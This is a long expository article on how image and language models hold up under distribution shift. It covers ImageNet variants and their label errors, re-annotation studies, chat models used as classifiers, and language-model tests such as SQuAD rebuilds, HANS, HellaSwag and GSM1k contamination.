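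In another experiment from the same year, people did better than most models. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, laid semi-transparent geometric masks over pictures from ten easy ImageNet classes. Six people, with no time limit, stayed above 93% at every mask strength. Most of the five models often got much worse from the weakest mask on, and the one clear exception had trained on such masks. The setup favoured people, since Zimmerli and colleagues had chosen this mask because it fooled some models especially well. LAION-C favoured models by giving people only 2.5 seconds. Whether people or models do better seems to depend on the distortion and the time limit, so neither experiment shows that models now beat people on unfamiliar pictures in general.

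Zimmerli and colleagues also measured how robustness varies with the amount of training data. For 36 models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images, they calculated the share of correctly classified images that each model got wrong after the images were altered, averaged over six kinds of alteration that included ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R. This share was 3.2 points lower with ten times as much training data, and 13.4 points lower with a model ten times larger. Some models trained on carefully selected data did better than others trained on far more, so training on more images is at best a slow way to make models robust.

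### Do such distortions matter in practice?

Sorting photographs covered in a thousand coloured stars, as LAION-C requires, has no practical use in itself. Li and colleagues present the dataset as a stand-in for shifts that nobody can list in advance, and accept that anything new to a web-trained model may have to be highly artificial. But in the large testbed of Taori and colleagues, robustness to corruptions mostly didn't carry over to newly collected photographs. I know of no evidence that a model's LAION-C score predicts its accuracy on a new hospital's slides or a new camera's photographs, and earlier results give little reason to expect it.

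The familiar variants are still useful for measuring accuracy under the specific conditions they contain. A company whose cameras work in fog wants to know how well a model classifies foggy pictures, whether or not the model was trained on them. ImageNet-C measures this as well as it ever did. But a good score is no longer strong evidence that the model will do well under other conditions.

Two recent papers offer other ways to test models on something unfamiliar. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (2026) tests 31 models on 14 kinds of distortion and places the pictures on a scale of how unfamiliar they are to people, so it doesn't depend on knowing what each model trained on. *DistortBench* (2026) has models identify the distortion instead of the object. The best of 18 models that take both images and text scored 61.9%, against 65.7% for a majority vote of people. The human figure is based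 on 233 pictures and could be anywhere from 59% to 72%, but the models' advantage over people on LAION-C's stickers and shapes doesn't extend to this task.

Real photographs can also be unfamiliar if they come from settings that people rarely post pictures of online. *ICONIC-444* (2026) contains 3.1 million high-resolution industrial images of the kind that people need to sort in practice, with tasks such as one on almonds. CLIP did worse than specialised methods both at classifying the images and at detecting those that belonged to none of the classes. CLIP would find fine distinctions between industrial products hard in any style of image, so the result doesn't separate the effect of unfamiliar images from that of unfamiliar categories.

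## What do current models score, and how far do label errors distort the scores?

Developers still use the ImageNet variants to compare new image models, although web training data probably includes most of the styles in these variants. The best models now correctly classify over 95% of ImageNet-R and over 90% of ImageNet-A. At that level, a few percent of faulty labels can affect scores as much as the models' own mistakes. Recent re-annotations of the ImageNet validation set found that far more than a few percent of its labels were faulty.

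### Three recent image encoders

There are published scores on ImageNet and five variants for three strong image encoders from 2025. *SigLIP 2* (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of Google DeepMind models trained on 10 billion web images and their texts. SigLIP 2 was trained to classify each pairing of picture and text separately as a match or not, whereas CLIP was trained to pick the right caption out of thousands. *Perception Encoder* (2025) describes a model trained on 5.4 billion captioned pictures and then, briefly, on 22 million captioned videos. DINOv3's developers mixed the ImageNet training images, without their labels, into a much larger web collection.

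The table gives top-1 accuracy in percent for the largest version of each model, with the original CLIP for comparison. The linear probes use ImageNet labels to fit a last layer, and the zero-shot models use none.

| Model | Test method | ImageNet | V2 | Sketch | R | A | ObjectNet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CLIP (2021) | Zero-shot | 76.2 | 70.1 | 60.2 | 88.9 | 77.1 | 72.3 |
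| SigLIP 2 | Zero-shot | 85.0 | 79.8 | 77.4 | 96.6 | 90.5 | 88.0 |
| Perception Encoder | Zero-shot | 85.4 | 80.2 | 76.5 | 96.5 | 92.6 | 88.2 |
| SigLIP 2 | Linear probe | 89.1 | 81.6 | 71.8 | 92.2 | 84.6 | 78.6 |
| Perception Encoder | Linear probe | 89.3 | 81.6 | 71.9 | 92.2 | 89.0 | 80.2 |
| DINOv3 | Linear probe | 88.4 | 81.4 | 71.3 | 91.1 | 86.9 | 79.0 |

The Perception Encoder team measured SigLIP 2's zero-shot scores on Sketch, R and A, which the SigLIP 2 paper doesn't report. The DINOv3 team ran all the linear probes, including those for the two competing models.

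The test method changes the scores more than the choice of model does. Fitting a last layer to ImageNet raises Perception Encoder's ImageNet accuracy by 3.9 points but lowers its ObjectNet accuracy by 8. Radford and colleagues found the same kind of trade-off with CLIP in 2021. Fitting a last layer also reduces effective robustness on V2. The logit line that Andreassen and colleagues fitted to ordinary models predicts 75.8% on V2 for a model with 85.4% on ImageNet, and zero-shot Perception Encoder scores 4.4 points above that. With a linear probe, the line predicts 81.3% and the model scores 81.6%. SigLIP 2 falls from 4.6 points above the line to 0.6, and DINOv3 is 1.4 points above it. On V2, the best encoders of 2025 therefore behave almost like ordinary ImageNet classifiers once they are fitted to ImageNet labels.

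The graduate students who built ImageNet-A scored an estimated 90% on it, and the two zero-shot models now score slightly higher. DINOv3, which was trained without captions, is within about 2 points of Perception Encoder on every set in the table, while its predecessor DINOv2 scored only 66.4% on ObjectNet and 81.1% on ImageNet-R. That fits the earlier finding that CLIP's robustness came more from its training images than from its captions.

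Models still lose accuracy on V2 and Sketch, the two variants that cover all 1,000 classes. The zero-shot models lose about 5 points on V2 and 8 to 9 on Sketch, while the linear probes lose 7 to 8 on V2 and about 17 on Sketch. Neither team reports ImageNet accuracy on the classes used in the other three variants, so these tables don't show the remaining gap on those. Small models also remain far weaker on the hard sets. The smallest Perception Encoder is 7 points less accurate than the largest on ImageNet and 30 points less accurate on ImageNet-A, partly because it takes images half as wide.

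Newer releases report less on the variants. *FG-CLIP 2* (2025) reports zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet and V2 that it describes as competitive with SigLIP 2. *TIPSv2* (2026) tests zero-shot classification only on ImageNet, and *Efficient Universal Perception Encoder* (2026) tests zero-shot and nearest-neighbour classification on ImageNet. Both also test tasks such as marking which pixels belong to which object.

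### Chat models as classifiers

Multimodal chat models such as GPT-4o take images as input and answer in free text. ImageNet accuracy requires one of 1,000 fixed labels, so evaluators must choose a prompt and a way to convert the model's answer into a label. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) compared the usual ways of doing this on 31,250 validation images from 625 classes.

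One option is to put all 1,000 class names in the prompt and ask for exactly one, but models often answer with something else. GPT-4o, for example, called one bird a seagull, which is not an ImageNet class. Earlier studies marked such answers wrong. Kisel and colleagues instead ran the answer and every class name through a text encoder and took the closest class name. They used the same matching for a prompt without a list, where the model names the object in the image. The table gives accuracy on the original labels, in percent.

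| Model | Answers outside the list | List, exact match | List, nearest name | No list, nearest name |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 26.8 | 43.4 | 52.7 | 62.0 |
| Qwen3-VL | 10.5 | 63.9 | 66.7 | 68.7 |
| InternVL3.5 | 0.9 | 64.1 | 64.3 | 59.2 |
| GPT-4o | 5.3 | 75.4 | 76.4 | 70.9 |

LLaVA-OneVision's accuracy on the same images varies by nearly 19 points depending on the test method. It scores 21 points below InternVL3.5 with exact matching, but 3 points above it without a list of class names. Earlier work concluded that chat models always do worse without a list, but it scored answers by searching for the class name as a string of text, which misses synonyms.

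Multiple choice gives much higher scores. On a sample of 625 images, GPT-4o got 99.6% right when it chose among the official label and three random classes. Its accuracy fell to 90.7% when the three alternatives were classes that a strong ImageNet classifier tends to confuse with the official one, and to 74.7% when it chose among all 1,000 classes. Only the last figure measures the same task as an ordinary ImageNet score.

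Scores also depend on how the request is formatted. LLaVA-OneVision scored 42.6% on the sample with one image per request and 27.2% with ten, while GPT-4o's accuracy barely changed. When all ten images came from the same class, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 75.8% to 86.0% on a larger sample, because it tended to give the whole batch one label. Asking for a class number instead of a name lowered Qwen3-VL's accuracy from 64.2% to 48.0%.

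With the best method for each, the chat models still trail dedicated image models on the original labels. GPT-4o's best score is 76.4%, compared with 84.1% for the largest SigLIP 2 and 90.1% for EVA-02, a vision transformer fine-tuned on ImageNet. More recent chat models have not closed this gap. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.4 scored 72.5% on nearly the whole validation set and SigLIP 2 scored 86.7%. That test used the prompt without a list, which had lowered GPT-4o's score by over 5 points, so it may understate GPT-5.4's accuracy. The labels also put chat models at a particular disadvantage.

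### What can be wrong with a label

*Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2024) traces many of ImageNet's faults to how the dataset was built. Crowd workers could only confirm or reject a single class name and were not shown the other 999, one of which might have fitted better.

The simplest fault is a wrong label. The class "tiger cat" should contain striped house cats, but it also contains tigers, which have their own class. OpenCLIP classified 24% of the "tiger cat" training images as tigers. An expert who checked the validation images for four classes from the weasel family found that the label was correct for 68% of the images labelled "mink", 44% of those labelled "weasel", 32% of those labelled "polecat", and 2% of those labelled "black-footed ferret". Black-footed ferrets are an endangered species, and most of the animals labelled as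 black-footed ferrets were pets.

Many ImageNet pictures have several valid labels. One photograph labelled "computer mouse" shows a desk with objects from at least 11 other ImageNet classes, including a printer and an iPod. The official label is usually the search term used to find the picture, and the object it names may not be the most prominent one.

Some ImageNet classes overlap, so a model can only guess which one an image is labelled with. ImageNet has separate classes for laptops and notebook computers, and OpenCLIP classified 36% of the training images labelled "laptop" as laptops and 45% as notebook computers. An elephant with tusks fits both the class for its species and the class "tusker". The class "sunglass" was meant for a lens that focuses sunlight to start a fire, but its images show sunglasses, which already had their own class.

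Some pictures have no valid label because they show only things outside the 1,000 classes, such as the voles and tayras in the weasel class. Whether a picture has a valid label can depend on the class name. All 50 validation images labelled "canoe" show kayaks, and ImageNet has no kayak class. OpenCLIP got 48% of them right when its prompt used "canoe" and 100% when it used "kayak". The training images for this class include many canoes, so there is a small distribution shift between its training and validation images.

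(There are also duplicates. Kisel and colleagues confirmed an earlier finding that 797 validation images appear in the training set too, under a different label. Removing them raised an ImageNet-trained network's accuracy by about one point.)

Correcting the labels is harder than finding faults in them. Several teams had re-annotated parts of the validation set, and 57% of the images had been reviewed more than once. Kisel and colleagues compared the reviews and found that all of them gave identical labels for only a third of the validation set.

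### Two re-annotations from 2026

The March 2026 study of chat models included new labels for its 625 classes, which leave out most wildlife except dogs. In August, the same group published ReImageNet, a re-annotation of all 50,000 validation images. Seven trained annotators worked through groups of related classes. They looked at each class's images before settling its definition, and drew a box around every object that stood out at first sight. Detectors and image models suggested labels that the annotators could accept or ignore.

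| Share of images (%) | 625 classes | All 1,000 classes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One valid label, the official one | 51.8 | 57.4 |
| Several valid labels, including the official one | 34.4 | 30.6 |
| Valid labels exist, but not the official one | 9.5 | 8.3 |
| No valid label | 4.3 | 3.8 |

Volkov and colleagues report that 12% of labels are wrong, which is the sum of the last two rows for the full set. More than one label is valid for 37.9% of images in the 625 classes and 33.3% in the full set. Earlier re-annotations found between 11% and 22%. The difference depends partly on how thoroughly the annotators looked. They first tried to label every object in the picture, but changed the rule after finding that this included socks and car wheels a few dozen pixels wide.

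The new labels have faults too. Kisel and colleagues ran a second review of images whose official label the annotators had rejected, and also showed reviewers GPT-4o's answer without naming its source. When GPT-4o had disagreed with the new labels, the reviewers adopted or added its answer about half the time. Among disputed images with a single new label, that label was completely wrong in 50.6% of cases. The August project therefore added a similar second review, which was still running at publication. Showing annotators chat models' answers may bias the labels towards those models, though the annotators don't know which model gave which answer.

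### Who gains from corrected labels

Volkov and colleagues scored ten models on the old and the new labels, leaving out images with no valid label. Under the new labels, any valid answer counts. These are eight of the ten, with ranks among all ten in brackets:

| Model | Original labels (%) | Corrected labels (%) | Gain (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EVA-02, fine-tuned on ImageNet | 91.3 (1) | 91.4 (1) | 0.1 |
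| EfficientNet-L2 | 89.8 (2) | 90.5 (2) | 0.7 |
| EfficientNetV2 | 87.1 (3) | 88.2 (5) | 1.2 |
| SigLIP 2, largest | 86.7 (4) | 89.0 (3) | 2.3 |
| DINOv3, nearest neighbours | 86.5 (5) | 87.7 (7) | 1.2 |
| SigLIP 2, medium | 85.8 (6) | 88.4 (4) | 2.6 |
| SigLIP | 84.9 (7) | 87.9 (6) | 3.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.5 (8) | 77.6 (8) | 5.1 |

The rankings from third to seventh place change, although some of those models are only a few tenths of a point apart. Models trained on ImageNet labels gain least, and chat models gain most (6.1 points for Qwen3-VL and 5.4 for Gemma 4).

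One explanation is that a network trained on ImageNet learns patterns in how the images were labeled, as well as what the objects look like. The March study allows a rough check because it reports how often each model was right under the old labels and how often it was right under both old and new. The difference is the share of images where the annotators rejected the official label and the model gave it anyway. For EVA-02 the difference is 90.1 − 84.4 = 5.8 points, after rounding. Images with rejected labels make up 9.5% of the set, so EVA-02 reproduced about 61% of those labels. The largest SigLIP 2 reproduced about 48% and GPT-4o 38%. Given how the second review went, some of the rejected labels were probably right. That would raise all three figures, but it doesn't explain why they differ so much.

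The rise for chat models in the March study, up to 10.8 points for PaliGemma 2, is inflated. Kisel and colleagues counted every answer as correct on the 4.3% of images with no valid label, whereas the August study excluded those images. Some of the gain also comes automatically from accepting several labels per image, which gives a model more ways to be right.

To restore a single correct label per image, Volkov and colleagues cropped 38,628 pieces from the validation images, each containing exactly one annotated object and as much background as would fit. Every model they tested lost about 10 points of accuracy or more on these crops. The largest SigLIP 2 scored 78.9% and EVA-02 scored 77.8%, although EVA-02 scored higher on whole images. Neither model had trained on such crops, so the test also introduces a distribution shift, but the result suggests that EVA-02's lead depends partly on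 the standard framing of the images.

Models still score lower on drawings, toys and other renditions under the corrected labels. On 410 validation images that show a rendition of the object and have a single valid label, the largest SigLIP 2 scored 3.8 points lower than on single-label images overall, DINOv3 7.3 points lower and EfficientNetV2 9.8 points lower. With so few images, each of these scores has a margin of error of 3 to 4 points.

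### How faulty labels create and hide gaps

Suppose that a share f of a test's labels is faulty, that a model gets a share a of the other images right, and that it happens to reproduce a share m of the faulty labels. Its measured accuracy is

measured accuracy = (1 − f) × a + f × m.

In an invented example with f = 10% and m = 0, even a perfect model scores 90%. The effect of faulty labels on the gap between two tests depends on which test has more of them.

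| | Faulty labels, old / new test | Real accuracy, old / new | Labels reproduced, old / new | Measured accuracy, old / new | Measured gap (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model A | 5% / 10% | 95% / 95% | 0 / 0 | 90.3% / 85.5% | 4.8 |
| Model B | 10% / 5% | 95% / 90% | 0 / 0 | 85.5% / 85.5% | 0 |
| Model C | 10% / 5% | 95% / 90% | 60% / 0 | 91.5% / 85.5% | 6.0 |

Model A appears to lose nearly 5 points, although it is equally good on both tests. Model B loses 5 points, but its scores show no drop. Model C recognises objects as well as model B, but it has learned the old test's labelling habits, so it scores 6 points higher than model B on that test and looks less robust. Fitting the last layer could produce some of this effect in the linear-probe rows of the first table, though nobody has measured how much.

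If 12% of the labels in the ImageNet validation set are wrong, a model that always gave valid answers would score at most 88% on the original labels, and less if it sometimes named a valid object other than the official one. EVA-02 scores 90.7% on all 50,000 images. Unless the new annotations are very inaccurate, it reached that score partly by reproducing wrong labels, and gains above 88% on the original labels do not reflect better object recognition.

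### Faults in the variants

ImageNet-C inherits the labels of the validation images, including the errors. The other variants use new pictures but the same class list, so their makers also had to distinguish laptops from notebooks. Volkov and colleagues estimated the number of wrong labels in the variants using two models that tend to make different mistakes, GPT-5.4 and the largest SigLIP 2, but have not re-annotated any variant.

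The two models gave the same answer for 6,801 of V2's 10,000 images, and that answer contradicted the V2 label for 11.15% of the 6,801. On the re-annotated validation set, their shared answers were wrong 4.74% of the time. If that error rate also holds on V2, the remaining 6.41% of the 6,801 images, or about 436, have faulty labels.

| Variant | Agreed answer contradicts the label (%) | Expected from the validation set (%) | Estimated faulty labels | Share of the variant (%) |
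| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet-V2 | 11.2 | 4.7 | 436 | 4.4 |
| ImageNet-A | 14.8 | 2.6 | 433 | 5.8 |
| ImageNet-R | 5.0 | 3.0 | 456 | 1.5 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 13.4 | 4.7 | 2,861 | 5.6 |
| ObjectNet | 9.0 | 5.3 | 436 | 2.3 |

Volkov and colleagues present these counts as lower bounds because the counts exclude images on which the two models disagree. But the bound holds only if the models share mistakes no more often on the variants than on the validation set, and the variants are harder. ImageNet-A contains only images that a classifier got wrong, so two models may well agree on the same wrong answer there. Many of the contradictions may also be second valid labels, which count as correct on the corrected validation set but not on the variants.

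They also conclude that the variants amplify ImageNet's errors, because the rates in the second column are 1.7 to 5.8 times those in the third. The figures don't support this conclusion, because they compare uncorrected labels on the variants with corrected labels on the validation set. Model predictions would also differ from the validation set's original labels more often than from its corrected ones. Someone would have to annotate V2 and the validation set by the same rules to find out whether V2 has more faulty labels.

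The closest evidence so far is the human study by Shankar and colleagues, in which models lost 5 to 8 points. Current zero-shot encoders lose about 5 points when scored against the official labels. If the label error rates of the two sets differ by a few points, correcting for this could remove most of that loss or nearly double it, depending on which set has more errors.

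## Do language models show the same pattern?

The regular drops in accuracy and the trend line could be specific to photographs, or even to ImageNet. Language models, which are neural networks that learn to predict text, can help test this because their data and tasks have little in common with image classification. The closest comparisons use models that researchers fine-tuned on one public dataset, much as they train classifiers on ImageNet. Comparisons with today's chat models are looser because each developer trains on a different and mostly undisclosed collection of text.

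### A reading test, rebuilt four times

SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, came out in 2016. It gives a model a paragraph from Wikipedia and a question, and the model has to mark the words in the paragraph that answer it. The usual score is

F1 = 2 × P × R / (P + R),

where P is the share of the marked words that belong to the accepted answer and R is the share of the accepted answer that the model marked. If the accepted answer is "eleven children" and the model marks only "eleven", P is 1, R is 0.5 and F1 is 67%.

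By 2020, the best models on SQuAD scored more than 40 points above the first baseline. That year, in *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, Miller, Krauth and colleagues built four new test sets for SQuAD, much as Recht and colleagues had built new test data for ImageNet. They took new paragraphs from Wikipedia, *New York Times* articles, Reddit posts and Amazon reviews of home and kitchen products. Mechanical Turk workers then wrote questions and answers under nearly the same instructions as in 2016. Because only the source of the text differs between the sets, the comparison is cleaner than most ImageNet variants allow.

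The researchers ran more than 100 models exactly as competitors had submitted them. They also answered about 1,000 questions per set themselves, after practising on 500.

| New test set | Average loss of the models (F1 points) | Loss of people (F1 points) | Slope of the line | r² |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wikipedia | 1.5 | 2.7 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| *New York Times* | 3.8 | 0.1 | 1.02 | 0.97 |
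| Reddit | 14.0 | 2.9 | 1.19 | 0.90 |
| Amazon | 17.4 | 3.0 | 1.36 | 0.89 |

The linear fits are as close as those for many ImageNet variants, and the Amazon fit improves on the probit scale, with r² rising to 0.94. Better models lose less on Reddit and Amazon, as they do on V2. People lose up to 3 points, which is more than they lose on V2 but far less than the models lose.

The new Wikipedia set is the direct counterpart of V2, but models lost almost nothing on it. The slope of 0.92 could still be a faint sign of overfitting, since the strongest models lost 2.7 points and a much weaker one lost only 0.7. Human scores also fell by 2.7 points, though, and that drop can't be due to overfitting. A simpler explanation is that answers in the new set are slightly less consistent, which would limit the highest scores.

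The researchers could not explain why Reddit and Amazon are so much harder than the newspaper. They compared the sets by type of answer, by how much the wording of the question differed from that of the passage, and by the reasoning required, but each factor explained at most a small part of the losses. Some models had also trained on five datasets besides SQuAD. The best of them, Delphi, beat every SQuAD-only model on Reddit and Amazon and was well above the line, but many others gained little or nothing. Extra training data had equally uneven effects on image classifiers.

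A single model can fall far from the trend even when most models follow it closely. XLNet, the top model on SQuAD, lost nearly 10 F1 points on the newspaper set, while a close variant with almost the same SQuAD score did not.

### 350 models on 16 tests

In *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models*, Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues (2022) built the closest language equivalent of the testbed of Taori and colleagues. They evaluated over 350 models, with 11 million to 175 billion parameters, on SQuAD and 15 other question-answering datasets. The other datasets included the four rebuilt sets and sets based on trivia questions, medical articles and school textbooks. SQuAD was the in-distribution test, and they plotted scores on the logit scale.

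Most models lost a lot of accuracy on the other datasets, and fully fine-tuned models followed one trend. Networks with different architectures were equally robust when the researchers fine-tuned them in the same way. Size had little effect on the effective robustness of BERT and GPT-2, two model families that each come in several sizes. Two training methods designed to increase robustness, RXF and FreeLB, stayed on the line, and so did methods that update only a small share of a model's parameters. (The architectures had learned from different text before fine-tuning, so the comparison between them is less controlled than it looks.)

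Two ways of using a model without changing its parameters gave higher effective robustness: zero-shot use, where the model sees only the passage and the question, and in-context learning, where the input also contains a few solved examples. The best in-context model was about as accurate on the shifted sets as the best fine-tuned one, though it scored more than 10 points lower on SQuAD.

Fine-tuning reduced effective robustness, much as it did for CLIP. As the researchers increased the number of training examples for GPT models from 16 to 1,024, SQuAD scores rose and average effective robustness fell. After training on a few examples, models that kept their original output layer and learned to write out the answer stayed more robust than models given a new output layer for marking words. This resembles Kumar and colleagues' finding that a new last layer can spoil good features, though the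 researchers did not test that mechanism here.

Comparing zero-shot and fine-tuned models has the same weakness as the early claims about CLIP, because SQuAD is in-distribution only for models trained on it.

Results on some datasets also differed from the averages. On SearchQA, a set of quiz-show questions with passages from Google searches, gains on SQuAD carried over only weakly, and most zero-shot and in-context models had no advantage. On DROP, where many questions require arithmetic, fine-tuned models improved quickly only after passing about 70 F1 on SQuAD.

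### A hundred copies of one model

The trend line is much less useful on a test where a shortcut gives wrong answers. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned the language model BERT 100 times on MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs. The task is to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. All 100 copies started from the same pre-trained model, and their training differed only in the order of the examples and the random starting values of the last layer.

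On new MNLI pairs, the copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and any two gave the same answer 93.1% of the time on average. McCoy and colleagues then tested them on HANS, which contains sentence pairs built to expose shallow strategies. One such strategy is to answer "follows" whenever the second sentence uses only words from the first. It works well on MNLI but fails on a pair such as "The pilot thanked the judge" and "The judge thanked the pilot". On pairs with subject and object swapped like this, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%, with chance at 50%.

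The copies were reasonably consistent on five of the six main groups of HANS questions, so the variation comes from the sixth, where word overlap misleads. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a later analysis of the same 100 copies, which found that those that handled these sentences fairly well and those that relied on word overlap occupied separate regions of low error in parameter space. Training can therefore end in either region, and the MNLI score does not indicate which.

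Networks tested on tumour slides from a new hospital varied in the same way. Mania and Sra attributed tight lines to the similarity of models, and the 100 copies are very similar on MNLI. But HANS contains many sentences of a kind on which they disagree, so their similarity on MNLI doesn't carry over to HANS. Random variation in training doesn't always matter so much for text. When Awadalla and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning of one large model with different random choices, its average robustness on the question-answering sets hardly changed.

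### Are the shifts in text too mild?

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP* (natural language processing), argue that many studies of text choose shifted tests by popularity and end up with easy ones. They fine-tuned a model on Amazon reviews to classify opinions as positive, negative or neutral, then tested it on other opinion datasets. They also measured how similar the datasets are by taking the cosine similarity between their average text representations and multiplying it by 100.

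| Test set | Similarity to the Amazon reviews | Score (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon product reviews (ID) | 100 | 90.9 |
| IMDb film reviews | 36.7 | 92.7 |
| Yelp business reviews | 49.2 | 89.3 |
| SST film review sentences | 33.7 | 75.2 |
| SemEval tweets | 24.7 | 49.9 |
| DynaSent, partly written to fool models | 57.3 | 47.4 |

The model did as well on IMDb film reviews and Yelp as on its own test set, which supports the objection. But this is partly because IMDb has no neutral reviews, which makes the choices easier than on Amazon. Similarity is also a poor guide to difficulty here. DynaSent is more similar to the Amazon reviews than IMDb is, but the model scored about 45 points lower on it.

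Yuan and colleagues assembled BOSS, a collection of 20 datasets for five tasks, and favoured shifted datasets that had low similarity to the training data and caused a large drop in performance for one chosen model. The second criterion has the same drawback as the filter behind ImageNet-A, since the size of the drop partly reflects how the datasets were chosen. Some of the drop may also come from harder text, since tweets may be harder for everyone to judge, including a model trained on tweets.

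The relation between ID and OOD scores in BOSS took three forms. In one, OOD scores rose linearly with ID scores. This held for every opinion dataset, every dataset on finding names in text, and most datasets on toxic comments. The slope was below one, so the gap between the scores widened as models improved, unlike on V2. The choice of models may explain much of this. Yuan and colleagues included barely trained models that score near zero on both tests, and a line from there to a model with a lower OOD score than ID score must have a slope below one.

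For question answering, the line bent upwards beyond a certain SQuAD score. On ANLI, a set of sentence pairs that people wrote to trip up models, OOD accuracy first fell and then rose as MNLI accuracy improved. It stayed between about 28% and 38%, close to the 33% expected from random guessing among three answers. The adversarial writing is a plausible reason for the fall. The question-answering bend resembles the one in ImageNet-A. The choice of tests may have contributed to the question-answering bend, because Yuan and colleagues preferred sets on which a model fine-tuned on the ID data did badly. But they chose the opinion sets by the same rule and got straight lines, so the choice can't be the whole explanation.

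BOSS's other findings match those of Awadalla and colleagues. None of the five methods meant to increase robustness was significantly better than plain fine-tuning. Specialised fine-tuned models did better on in-distribution questions, while large models given a few examples in the input did better on out-of-distribution ones.

### SWAG and its filter

Taori and colleagues compared ImageNet-A with *SWAG* (2018), a common-sense test that BERT nearly solved within months. SWAG has 113,000 multiple-choice questions, each giving the caption of a video clip and four possible next events, one of which is the real next caption. A language model wrote the wrong endings. When a committee of other models could easily recognise one as false, the procedure replaced it with a harder one.

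In *HellaSwag*, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) investigated why the filter had failed to keep the test hard. They fine-tuned BERT on damaged versions of the questions. Its accuracy was 86.7% on the normal test and 74.8% when the caption was removed, leaving only the four endings. Shuffling the words within each ending lowered accuracy by less than 10 points. With both kinds of damage, BERT still got 60.4%, compared with 25% for guessing, and did better than earlier models had done on intact questions. Much of what BERT had learned was therefore how machine-written endings differ from human ones.

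The filter had removed the differences that the committee could detect and left the subtler ones. To confirm this, Zellers and colleagues repeated the filtering with BERT as the judge. BERT's accuracy never fell below about 75% on endings from the old text generator, but it fell below 30% on endings from a stronger one.

They used the stronger combination to build SWAG's successor, HellaSwag, on which people scored 95.6% and the best BERT scored 47.3%. A BERT trained on SWAG answered only 34.6% of HellaSwag's questions correctly. ImageNet-A and SWAG both became easier for models stronger than the ones used to filter them, but for SWAG there is direct evidence that the higher scores came largely from a shortcut.

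### New arithmetic problems for chat models

For large language models, the most thorough replication of the V2 experiment is based on GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 school arithmetic word problems that OpenAI released in 2021. Its test questions have been online since then, so any later model may have been trained on them. Researchers call this contamination.

Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) built GSM1k, a new set of problems modeled on GSM8K, and named the work of Recht and colleagues as a major inspiration in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. They paid people to write problems with the same number of solution steps as those in GSM8K, without help from any language model, and kept 1,205 of 2,108 after three rounds of checks. Finally, they matched the sizes of the answers to those in GSM8K. An answer's size is known exactly, so this step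 avoided the lucky votes that made V2 too hard.

They also tested whether the two sets are equally hard. Workers trying to pick out the one new problem among four old ones succeeded 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Fourteen people solved an average of 4.07 old problems and 4.36 new ones in 15 minutes. Two models that either predate GSM8K's publication or were trained without its questions did about equally well on both sets.

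Here the results part from V2. Every image classifier lost accuracy on V2, but on GSM1k the losses depended on the developer. Almost every version of Microsoft's Phi and most of the models from the French company Mistral did worse on the new problems, by up to 8% in the worst cases. The strongest GPT, Gemini and Claude models of 2024 lost little or nothing, and several Claude models did slightly better. Harder questions would have lowered everyone's score, so they can't explain a loss that affects some families and spares others. (With about 1,200 questions per set, a gap of less than 3 points could be luck.)

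A model can also lose accuracy on new problems and still solve many of them. Phi-2 lost 6% but solved more than half of GSM1k, about as many problems as Llama 2 70B, which has over 25 times as many parameters.

### Do leaked questions explain the losses?

A model tends to assign a higher probability to text it has seen in training. Zhang and colleagues therefore computed, for each model and each GSM8K question,

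(1/c) × Σ_i log p(x_i | x_1, …, x_{i−1}),

where x_i is the i-th piece of the text, p is the probability the model gives it after reading the earlier pieces, and c is the number of characters. Models with higher values tended to have larger gaps between the two tests. The rank correlation was 0.36, though the abstract gives the same number as a squared correlation. Under either reading, most of the variation has some other source.

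Some models were exceptions. Two versions of Mistral's Mixtral 8x22B had the lowest and highest values of all, but similar gaps. Math-Shepherd, one of the most overfitted models, had a fairly low value. It was trained on feedback about individual solution steps, which may have conveyed the correct reasoning without the questions themselves. Llemma's developers found a few GSM8K problems in its published training data, but the Llemma models showed hardly any gap.

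Developers can also overfit without any leak, by collecting training problems that resemble the benchmark or by choosing the version of a model that scores best on it. Recht and colleagues looked for the second kind of overfitting in ImageNet and did not find it. Zhang and colleagues lean towards thinking that the strongest models can solve problems of this level whether or not they have seen the test. Their main evidence is that Mistral Large is the only Mistral model without a gap, since Mistral is unlikely to have protected only its largest model from leaks.

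### Altered problems

Writing new problems is slow, so others alter the old ones. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates and filled each with new names and numbers 50 times. In a second test, GSM-NoOp, they added a clause that has no bearing on the answer, such as a remark that five of the kiwis someone picked were rather small. These are some of their results, in percent:

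| Model | Original 100 questions | New names and numbers | Irrelevant clause added |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0 | 82.1 | 22.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 87.0 | 79.1 | 22.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 74.0 | 74.6 | 18.6 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 77.4 |

Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that language models match patterns from their training data instead of reasoning. The middle column is weak evidence for that. With 100 questions, a score of 87% has a margin of error of nearly 7 points, and their significance test treated the score on the original questions as exact. Ivanova and colleagues objected in 2025 that both scores come from samples. Mirzadeh and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that the losses are not statistically significant when both scores are treated that way. The new versions also have somewhat more three-digit answers, so they may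 be slightly harder.

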